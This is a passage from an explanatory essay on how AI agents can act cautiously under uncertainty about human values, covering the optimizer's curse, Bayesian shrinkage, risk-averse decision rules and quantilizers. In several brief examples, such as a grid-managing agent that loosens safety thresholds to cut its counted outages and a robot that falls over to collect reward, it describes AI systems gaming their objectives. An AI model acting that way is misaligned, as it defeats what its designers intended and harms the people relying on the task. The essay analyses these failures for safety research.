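Armstrong makes a related distinction between uncertainty about values and fuzziness in human concepts. An agent may be unsure whether an unconscious patient feels pain, and a better brain scan might settle the matter. It may also have to judge whether a very incomplete copy of someone's mind is still that person, which perhaps no discovery could settle because the concept of a person has no sharp boundary. The agent could assign 50% in both cases and would act the same way in a one-off decision, but only uncertainty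 gives it a reason to investigate. If the 10% doubt about plan B is fuzziness, investigation can't resolve it, and with a bad value of −1000 the agent does best to settle for plan A.

### The optimizer's curse

A value distribution can also start from an estimate with a margin of error. Suppose an agent scores many plans, knowing that each score may be too high or too low, and picks the plan with the highest score. Even if each score is right on average, the chosen plan's score will usually be too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

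*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a person who picks it expects 0.85 and gets 0. The expected disappointment is 1.54 with ten options and would be about 4.9 with a million. It grows slowly because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution, and it would grow faster if they were more common.

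On average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value. This follows because its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, that estimate is correct on average, and the best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If they are −1, 0 and 1, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to a simulation error. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If two estimates are always too high or too low by the same amount, choosing between them introduces no bias.

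The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose that the true values of options like these are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that an estimate V has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Given the estimate, the expected true value is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − μ)

This formula shrinks the estimate toward μ, and shrinks it more when the error is larger. If the prior and the error sizes are right, picking the option with the highest shrunken estimate leads to no disappointment on average, because each shrunken estimate already accounts for everything the agent has seen, including which estimate was highest.

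A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, gives an example that can be used to test the formula. There are ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, with random errors that have a standard deviation of about 8.2. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of these nine boxes contains 45 coins.

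Suppose someone believes beforehand that such boxes contain 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are normal, their estimate for the noisy box moves 27% of the way from 45 to 60, to 49.1, so they take the exact box and get 50 coins. Another person also expects an average of 45, but with a standard deviation of 10. Their estimate moves 60% of the way, to 54.0, so they open the noisy box and find 45 coins. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same labels. The choice switches from the exact box to the noisy one at a prior standard deviation of about 5.8.

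If all ten labels were equally unreliable and the same prior applied to every box, shrinkage would not change the boxes' order. The person would expect less but still open the box with the highest label. The correction changes a decision only when the agent understands some options better than others, for example when it must choose between a familiar world and a strange one with a higher score.

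The box example also shows that symmetric doubt can matter when the errors are symmetric around the true value. A label well above what such boxes usually contain is more likely to be too high than too low, so the average correction is downward. In Armstrong's proof, the possible corrections canceled because they were symmetric around the proxy's score.

### Priors and calibration

The person with the wider prior could have done better by learning from the labels. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis also treats the mean and spread of the true values as unknown and uses the data to help estimate them. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. Label errors alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so the boxes' contents can't differ much. With 48.6 as the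 mean of the contents and the remaining 5 as their variance, the formula gives 49.4 coins for the box labeled 60, so the person picks the exact box.

This works because the labels give the size of their errors, and anyone can check this by opening some boxes and counting. When an AI estimates how good a possible world would be, nobody can check the estimate against the true value. People can judge that world themselves, but their judgments also contain errors, often the same ones that misled the AI.

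In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski retracts an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning eliminates predictable disappointment. The argument for that claim assumes that the agent's prior is correct. If the second person treats their prior as fixed, they could open a thousand noisy boxes labeled 60, expecting 54 coins and finding 45 each time, without ever changing what they expect from the next box. An observer could predict each disappointment.

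Demski therefore wants calibration as well, meaning that nobody could improve the agent's estimates just by raising or lowering every estimate of a given size. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee this in general. Some other learning methods do, but only eventually, so they offer little protection in situations the agent has rarely met. Suppose an agent is well calibrated on 10,000 ordinary plans, and one plan in 100,000 has a flaw that hugely inflates its score. There is a 90% chance that the agent has never seen the flaw. If it then searches a billion plans, about 10,000 of them will have the flaw, and those will rank highest.

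Making the prior very broad does not always make an agent safer. It can ensure that no plausible hypothesis about value has a tiny probability, but the other hypotheses can still outweigh one with substantial probability when the agent averages. A broader prior can even make an agent less cautious. In the box example, the person with the broader prior trusted the label of 60 because they thought it quite possible for a box to contain 60 coins.

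### When no hypothesis is true

A prior can contain many hypotheses and still leave out the correct one. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, which means that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is correct. Demski doubts that this assumption can hold for a real agent, because the agent is a small part of a world much more complicated than any model it can store. The assumption could also fail for values because people may not have a true utility function.

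An agent can become confident in something false if it never considers the truth. For example, an agent might believe that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and consider both equally likely, when the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Once there have been six more heads than tails, the agent is 99.4% sure that the coin favors heads. A later run of tails can make it equally sure of the opposite. The agent never settles on either belief, and it spends most of its time very confident in a false one. Similarly, an agent that considers only "people want comfort" and "people want freedom" could swing between them as it watches people who want some of each.

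Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it can't be expected to perform well unless its prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They define rewards as weighted sums of features. If the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would score dirt, grass, lava and target correctly, and every reward the robot considered would be wrong.

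Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary, but thinks that a designer can ensure it. He defines the values the AI should have as the output of a specified process, which uses stated assumptions to infer values from observations of people. The right answer is then in the set of possible outputs by definition, as long as the set is large enough. Demski replies that designers may have to use a smaller set in practice, and that methods that don't assume realizability seem to fit better with the fact that humans don't exactly have a utility function. Also, if the stated assumptions are wrong, the AI may learn exactly what Armstrong's process outputs, and that output may still not be what people value.

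### Variables that every hypothesis leaves out

The truth is also missing from the agent's hypotheses if they all omit something that people care about. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent then pushes the omitted feature to its lowest possible level, so the harm depends on how low that level is. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, beauty could not fall below 0. If it could fall to −10, an agent that maximizes only happiness would push it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the true value would drop from 4.25 to about −5.7.

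Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalize this with a condition called compactness, which roughly means that if any feature goes far enough up or down while the world stays within its resource limit, the true value eventually drops below any given level. They prove that compactness holds exactly when every proxy is potentially ruinous. A proxy is potentially ruinous if, for any level of true value, it omits a feature such that maximizing the proxy eventually brings the true value to that level or below and keeps it there, provided the feature's minimum is low enough.

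Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem only describes what would happen if the minimum were low enough. In the happiness and beauty example, compactness holds, but with a minimum of 0 the agent can still improve a poor starting point. The condition is too strong because it rules out every account of value that limits how bad things can get, including one in which nothing is worse than −1000. Neth rescales the example so that the true value stays between 0 and 1 without changing which worlds are better than which. Compactness now fails, but the agent destroys beauty just as before.

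Neth proposes simpler conditions. One is that in any best achievable world, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. This is enough to show that maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. These results describe where optimization ends up if it continues long enough, but not how quickly the damage appears, so a proxy may be useful for a while.

Uncertainty about events does not help, since Neth shows that the results still hold if each feature's level is replaced by its expected level. Uncertainty about value helps only if a hypothesis with enough weight includes the missing feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the agent can reach the best world by updating its proxy as it goes. At each point, the proxy has to cover the features that currently affect true value the most and the least relative to the resources they use, while the rest stay fixed. Neth objects that identifying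 these features requires measuring true value, and people use proxies because they can't do that.

### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer could try to fill the gaps by telling the agent more about what people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a minimum for how much the designer has to tell it. In one example, a software agent manages an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The designer can fix that fault once someone notices it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

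The model has two baselines for the agent's performance. The first is an uninformed policy, which acts without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's values. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an uninformed goal, an arbitrary objective that a highly capable agent pursues with full knowledge of its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world for a purpose unrelated to anything people want. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T between the two baselines.

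Let ε be the average true value achieved by the best uninformed goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To reach the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's true values:

(1 / p) × [T × log₂(T / ε) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T) / (1 − ε))]

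The expression in square brackets grows as ε shrinks, that is, as acceptable outcomes become less likely to occur by chance. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If the outcomes fall into a thousand groups and only one group, unknown to the designer, will be reachable, the agent will pursue the highest-scoring outcome in that group. To be safe, the objective must rank an acceptable outcome first in nearly every group, and identifying each one takes information.

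The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The designer specifies the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected score.
- The objective scores outcomes only, and ignores the actions that led to them.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
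- The true values are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

True values range from −1 to 1, and the best uninformed goal is assumed to have an average value of at least 0.

With T = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. At one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the amount could be much larger, because specifying one outcome for the grid agent, a full record of everything it will observe, might take terabytes, and millions or billions of such outcomes might be necessary. For the bracketed expression to be that large, ε would have to be so close to zero that writing it out as a decimal would fill terabytes. The theorem is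 proven, but whether the required amount is impractical depends on these estimates.

The least realistic assumption is that the values of outcomes are independent, because people who know that one world is good can usually tell that a very similar one is good too. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with the same true value and keeping only the values of different groups independent. The same formula applies, with p now the highest probability of reaching any one group. If some group is almost always reachable, p is close to 1, and in the example the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups will be about as hard to reach as single outcomes, but their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are reachable or none are. In most environments, at least one outcome from a broad group, such as all the worlds in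 which people remain healthy and free, could well be reachable.

The theorem still applies to an agent that averages over a value distribution. The proof begins with an ideal agent, which uses whatever the designer has communicated to work out the expected true value of every outcome, then maximizes that value. Marklund and colleagues show that replacing any other score with this average never lowers expected performance. Averaging also adds no information about the designer's values. The minimum they prove for the ideal agent therefore applies to agents with cruder objectives too, including one that scores each outcome by its worst plausible value, since that is still one fixed score per outcome.

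The theorem does not cover an agent that holds back from maximizing its score. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even a tiny amount of information about the designer's values can do better than an uninformed policy if it stays close enough to such policies. The theorem also does not cover an agent that keeps learning about values after it starts to act, whether from feedback, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, or from observation. That agent doesn't need instructions for every environment in advance, because it can ask about the one it is in. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such learning would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

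## Decision rules that give bad possibilities extra weight

An agent that maximizes the mean still prefers plan B to plan A when the bad value is −30. A designer who finds that reckless can lower the bad value, as Armstrong recommends, or keep the values and change the rule that combines them. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed many such rules.

### Five ways to score plan B

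Let r be the value of plan B's world, which is 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. Plan A's value is certain, so all of these rules score it at 5, and the agent picks plan B only if plan B scores above 5.

| Rule | Formula | Score of plan B | The agent prefers plan A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[r] | 6 | never |
| Worst case | min r | −30 | always |
| Tail average | average of r over the worst fraction t of cases | −30 at t = 10%, −10 at 20%, 2 at 50% | t is below 80% |
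| Variance penalty | E[r] − λ × Var[r] | 6 − 144λ, or 3.1 at λ = 0.02 | λ is above 1/144, about 0.007 |
| Entropic rule | −b log E[exp(−r/b)] | −8.5 at b = 10, 5.2 at b = 100 | b is below about 82 |

The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, while the tail average depends on both how likely the bad case is and how bad it is. When t is above 10%, the tail includes all the bad cases and some good ones, so the score is 10 − 4/t.

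Financial analysts call the tail average "conditional value at risk". Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer it to value at risk, which reports only the value at the edge of the tail. Under plan B, for example, the agent has a 90% chance of getting at least 10, so the value at risk at that level is 10 however low the bad value is.

The variance penalty has a different fault. It lowers a plan's score for good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 19 and its variance is 729, so at λ = 0.02 it scores 4.4. The agent would choose plan A, which is worth 5, even though this one is always worth at least 10. The entropic rule with a comparable setting, b = 25, gives the same plan a score of 12.6.

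The settings λ and b have meaning only relative to the scale of the values. If the designer doubles every value, they must also double b and halve λ, or the agent's choices may change. The scale doesn't affect the agent's choices under the other three rules.

### An adversary who pays to distort the probabilities

The entropic rule follows from a simple story about an adversary. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) apply this story to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score highly on a reward model shaped by people's judgments. They replace the reward model's single score with a distribution p(r) and ask which single number the training should use.

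In the story, an adversary replaces p with a distribution Q of its own choosing, in order to make the average as low as possible. Distortion costs the adversary b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to Q, which is the average of log(Q(r)/p(r)) under Q. The divergence is zero if Q equals p and grows as the two move apart. The score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

score = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q‖p) }

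The solution takes three steps:

1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one value to another can't lower the total. So r + b × log(Q(r)/p(r)) must be the same for every value r that p allows.
2. This gives Q(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/b) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/b)] makes the probabilities sum to one. The adversary multiplies the probability of each value by a factor that grows exponentially as the value falls.
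3. For this Q, the cost b × KL(Q‖p) equals −E_Q[r] − b log C. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves −b log C, which is the entropic rule.

For plan B at b = 10, the adversary raises the chance of the bad case from 10% to 86%. The average falls to −24.3, and adding the adversary's penalty of 15.8 gives a total of −8.5. At b = 100, distortion is penalized so heavily that the adversary raises the chance only to 14%. The average is then 4.3, and adding the penalty of 0.9 gives a total of 5.2.

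As b grows without limit, the adversary distorts the probabilities less and less, and the score approaches the mean. As b shrinks toward zero, the penalty for distortion vanishes, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest value, and the score approaches the worst case. At b = 1, plan B already scores −27.7. The tail average can be described similarly, except that distortion carries no penalty and the adversary can multiply no probability by more than 1/t. At t = 20%, it can raise the chance of the bad case fivefold, to 50%, which gives the −10 in the table.

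The variance penalty is an approximation. For large b, the entropic score expands into a series:

score = μ − σ²/(2b) + κ₃/(6b²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean, which is negative when the long tail is on the low side. Stopping after the second term gives a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b), which is exact if the distribution is Gaussian. At b = 100, this approximation scores plan B at 5.28, close to the entropic score of 5.20. At b = 10, it gives −1.2 instead of −8.5, because it ignores how lopsided plan B's outcomes are. Below b = 2, it scores plan B lower than −30, its worst possible outcome. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten reward models, where eight rate a suspect response highly and two flag it.

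They still recommend the variance penalty when there are only a few reward models. With five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and estimates of the later terms are even worse. Small samples also limit every rule in the table. If each of five models independently had a 10% chance of detecting plan B's flaw, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did. Plan B would then score 10 under every rule.

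The same paper also derives an opposite version of the entropic rule, b log E[exp(r/b)], which raises the score of an uncertain option. It comes from treating "this response is optimal" as an event whose probability grows exponentially with the reward, then averaging over the possible rewards in the usual Bayesian way. At b = 10, plan B scores 9.0 by this formula. So uncertainty about value doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. The entropic rule is cautious because it assumes an adversary, and a designer needs some reason to plan as if there were one.

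### Unknown probabilities and attitudes to risk

One reason is that the agent may not know the probabilities. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between two bets, and then between two others:

- $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black. Most people prefer red.
- $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people prefer black or yellow.

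No single probability of drawing black explains both choices, as Lara Buchak notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The first choice implies that this probability is below one third, and the second implies that it is above. People seem to prefer bets with known chances, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains such choices by assuming that the person has a set of probability distributions. The person computes an option's expected utility under each distribution and scores the option by the lowest result. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the bet on black scores $0 and the bet on red scores $33. The bet on red or yellow also scores $33, while the bet on black or yellow scores $67 because its chance is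 known.

This maxmin rule is milder than the worst-case rule in the table, because it still averages within each distribution. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of plan B's bad case is between 5% and 20%. Plan B's average is between 2 and 8, and the rule uses the lowest average, so plan B scores 2 and the agent picks plan A. The agent would pick plan B if it could rule out any chance above 12.5%. In a softer version, the agent mixes its best estimate with the minimum. If the best estimate is 10%, the agent picks plan B only when it gives that estimate more than 75% of the weight.

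Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person follows the maxmin rule, for some utility function and some set of distributions, exactly when their preferences meet certain conditions. Most are standard, including completeness, transitivity and continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition says that mixing the same third option into two others doesn't change which of the two is preferred. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's value doesn't depend on the unknown facts. They also add uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

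They weaken independence because it rules out a preference for hedging. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet on red and a bet on black seem equally good, but the odds of each are unknown. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. A person who dislikes unknown odds therefore has a reason to prefer the coin toss to either bet. The theorem derives the set of distributions from preferences a person already has, so an AI's designer can't use it to choose which set to give the AI.

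The smooth ambiguity model, which the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, replaces the minimum with a gradual penalty. The agent has a probability μ(Q) for each candidate distribution Q, and it scores an option by

Σ μ(Q) × φ(E_Q[u])

where u is utility and φ is a curve that flattens as it rises, so that low averages count for more. If φ(x) = −exp(−x/b), the model ranks options as the entropic rule does, but it applies the rule only to the averages of the different hypotheses. Suppose plan B's 10% were an agreed chance of an accident, with every value hypothesis giving the same value to each outcome. Its average would be 6 under every hypothesis, and it would keep that score. If the 10% is doubt about which value hypothesis is true, plan B scores −8.5 at b = 10. An agent that simply averages can't make this distinction.

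Other theories justify caution even when all the probabilities are known. In *Risk and rationality*, Buchak (2013) argues that expected utility theory is too narrow and that a rational person may give special attention to the worst or best case. In her encyclopedia article, she compares two people who would rather have one cup of coffee than a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory has to represent both preferences by assigning less utility to the second cup.

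Buchak's own rule starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function w of the probability of doing at least that well. Plan B scores −30 + w(0.9) × 40. If w(p) = p, this score is the mean. If w(p) = p², the score is 2.4, and the agent picks plan A. The agent's choice switches at w(0.9) = 0.875. Buchak also considers it rational to focus on the best case, so her theory permits an agent to be cautious but doesn't require it.

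### Sure-thing reasoning and inconsistency over time

All these departures from expected utility conflict with the sure-thing principle, the principle that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. In each of Ellsberg's pairs, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. If the ball is not yellow, both pairs offer the same choice between red and black, so someone who bets on red in the first pair should also do so in the second.

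A defender of ambiguity aversion can answer that the yellow balls do matter. Nobody knows how many balls are black, but exactly 60 are black or yellow, so adding a payment on yellow to the bet on black gives it known odds. Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the refinement strategy, is to describe outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million dollars is worse than just winning nothing, because it comes with regret. Once regret is counted, the person may be maximizing expected utility. For an AI, this amounts to Armstrong's proposal, since it moves the reason for caution into the values.

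The economist Peter Hammond raised a more practical objection in 1988. He proved that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility will either make plans and then abandon them, or base choices on something other than their consequences. Ellsberg's urn can illustrate this. Suppose an agent with maxmin preferences will learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $100. If it isn't, the agent must bet $100 on red or black. In advance, the plan to bet on black is worth $67, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. The plan to bet on red could be worth as little as $33, so the agent plans to bet on black.

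Then the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each distribution in its set, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the higher minimum chance, so the agent switches. By its own earlier standards, the switch costs $33, and it would have paid up to that much to remove the later choice. An AI that could modify itself would have the same reason to change its decision rule.

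The agent can avoid the reversal by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it. It then bets on black partly because of what it would have won if the ball had been yellow, even though it knows the ball isn't yellow. Some philosophers find this irrational, while others think it is an acceptable consequence of the agent's preferences.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds that reply into the way the agent updates. The agent has a set of distributions and maximizes the minimum expected utility across them, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. When it excludes an event, it keeps a record of how much that event would have contributed under each distribution, so it still bets on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow. Kosoy and Appel designed the theory mainly for agents that can't assume realizability. A hypothesis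 may describe only some regularities of the world, and the agent can rely on those without a complete model of everything else.

### An early test with uncertain rewards

The theories above concern options whose scores a person could work out by hand. A robot needs a way to find a cautious policy among a vast number of possible ones. Brown and colleagues provided one for tail averages over reward hypotheses. Their robot watches demonstrations, computes a distribution over the reward functions that could explain them, and then maximizes

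m × (mean return) + (1 − m) × (tail average of the return)

where the return is the total reward that a policy earns over time, with later rewards counting for less. The number m sets the balance between performance and caution. Plan B with a 10% tail would score 36m − 30, so the robot would accept it only if m were above 97%. Brown and colleagues showed that the best policy is the solution to a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. On a laptop, their method handled problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

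Their first test used no demonstrations. A factory machine passes through four stages of age, and at each stage the agent can replace its parts or do nothing. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very costly, and the worst possible costs grow as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 possible reward functions and measured risk by the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. The agent that maximized the mean never replaced anything. The most cautious agent always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the second and third, choosing at random as a hedge, like the coin toss with the urn. Agents between these two extremes gave up a little average return for much better returns in the worst cases.

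In the second test, a robot had to reach the exit of a small grid of white and red cells. The one demonstration crossed only white cells, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. The policy with the best mean return took a shortcut through red. One cautious version scored policies by their own returns. It still crossed one red cell, because under some hypotheses white cells also carried a penalty, which made a longer path risky. The other cautious version scored each policy by how much better or worse it did than the demonstrator under the same hypothesis. At its most cautious setting, it avoided red entirely.

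Comparing each policy with a demonstrator also removes a problem with the worst-case planner in inverse reward design, which made choices that depended on where each reward function had its zero point. If one hypothesis adds 50 to the return of every policy, it also adds 50 to the demonstrator's return, so the difference between the two stays the same.

Both versions did better in their worst outcomes than an older method that plans for the worst reward function and another that ignores risk. But the researchers measured returns against the robot's own distribution of rewards, not against a true reward, so the results show that the method does well if the distribution is right. Brown and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee safety and that the distribution is hard to compute for complex tasks. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later extended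 the method to continuous states and actions, such as those of a robot arm.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tried a cruder rule on a simulated ground robot. The robot gives each type of terrain the average of its plausible rewards, unless the demonstrations leave the reward very uncertain, in which case it assigns the lowest reward on its list. The robot completely avoided the dangerous terrain in two of three test scenes, and in all three, less of its path crossed that terrain than with related methods. Unlike in the tests by Brown and colleagues, the experimenters defined the danger independently of the robot's beliefs.

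Tail averages are more common when the uncertainty is about events than when it is about value. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in varied simulations and then moved it to an unfamiliar task, such as driving a wider car. The agent ranked its plans by the worst half of their predicted outcomes, and it had fewer failures and higher rewards than the standard methods tested. The agent took the reward function as given, so its caution about crashing did not extend to the possibility that the reward was wrong.

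### Quantilizers

An agent with a cautious rule still searches for the plan with the highest score, so the optimizer's curse can affect it too. A quantilizer instead keeps the ordinary score and limits the search. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

The designer first chooses a base distribution D over actions, such as how often trusted people would take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to D. At q = 1, it imitates the people. As q approaches zero, it picks the action with the highest expected utility among those they might take. Suppose people would choose plan B once in 20 times and plan A otherwise, and plan B has the higher expected utility. A quantilizer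 with q = 10% then picks each plan half the time.

Cutting the distribution down to a fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Suppose each action also has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the score omits. Then

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

Suppose people would choose a disastrous plan once in 10,000 decisions, and its hidden harm is 1,000. The average hidden harm of their decisions is then 0.1. The quantilizer's average is at most 1 with q = 10%, and at most 10 with q = 1%. If the disastrous plan has the highest score of all, a maximizer picks it every time and causes a hidden harm of 1,000. The designer only needs to know that people rarely choose the disastrous plan, not which plan it is.

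Choosing from a smaller top fraction q of people's plans raises the average score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the top fraction has an average score of 100 − 50q. If the average hidden harm across all the plans is 0.1, the average in the top fraction could be as high as 0.1/q, which leaves a guaranteed value of 100 − 50q − 0.1/q. That is 49.9 for imitation (q = 100%), 94 at q = 10%, and 95.5 at the best setting, about 4.5%. It then falls to 89.5 at q = 1% and to about zero at q = 0.1%. The designer must know the average hidden harm to find the best setting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that someone who doesn't know it can keep lowering q and see apparent improvements until the system suddenly fails.

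Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the designer knows only the average hidden harm of the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual actions tends to settle on one action, which could carry all the hidden harm. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer by drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best, which needs little computation. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most N, so the best of ten has the same bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 10%.

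The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that the score leaves out costs but not large benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose half of people's plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks only harmful plans. When hidden benefits and costs have no limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. When hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or maximization has the best guarantee.

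In experiments, quantilizers have beaten maximizers more reliably than they have beaten imitation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid in which one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while the good tiles showed their true reward of 0.9. Ordinary learners couldn't overcome the false reward, but quantilizing helped. Carey used three games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot was meant to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximizer learned to fall over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, at the strictest setting, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

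Repeated decisions weaken the bound quickly. If an agent quantilizes at 10% in each of ten decisions, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times more likely than the base distribution does. To keep the total factor at 10, it would have to choose from the top 79% each time, which is close to imitating the base distribution. It could instead rank complete plans and quantilize once, but then it would need a trusted distribution over those plans.

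A quantilizer with a poor base distribution offers little protection. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), quantilizers that draw uniformly from all available options are among the decision rules that tend to seek power. The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer would hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI argues that it would not if the base distribution makes doing so very unlikely, while *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. Suppose the base distribution consists of plans people would choose, and 1% of those plans involve starting a powerful optimizer. If those plans scored highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% would always choose one of them.

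## How bad the worst possibility may be

To replace the original comment's "-ALOT" with a number, a designer has to choose a unit and a zero point for each value hypothesis, and decide whether values have a lowest possible level.

### Putting the hypotheses on one scale

Multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by a positive number leaves its preferences as they were, but it can change which option has the highest average over several hypotheses. Suppose an agent assigns 99% to a hypothesis under which plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 10. The remaining 1% goes to a hypothesis that favors plan A, and the designer can write down its values in different units:

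| Values under the 1% hypothesis | Average of plan A | Average of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | 4.95 + 0.01 = 4.96 | 9.9 | B |
| A = 1,000, B = 0 | 4.95 + 10 = 14.95 | 9.9 | A |

Both rows describe the same preferences, even over gambles, but the agent's choice reverses once the gap between the two values exceeds 495.

Philosophers encountered this problem when asking how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend averaging how strongly each theory supports an option, weighted by the theory's probability. This requires measuring every theory's support in a common unit, and one way to look for such a unit is to find a case on which two theories agree.

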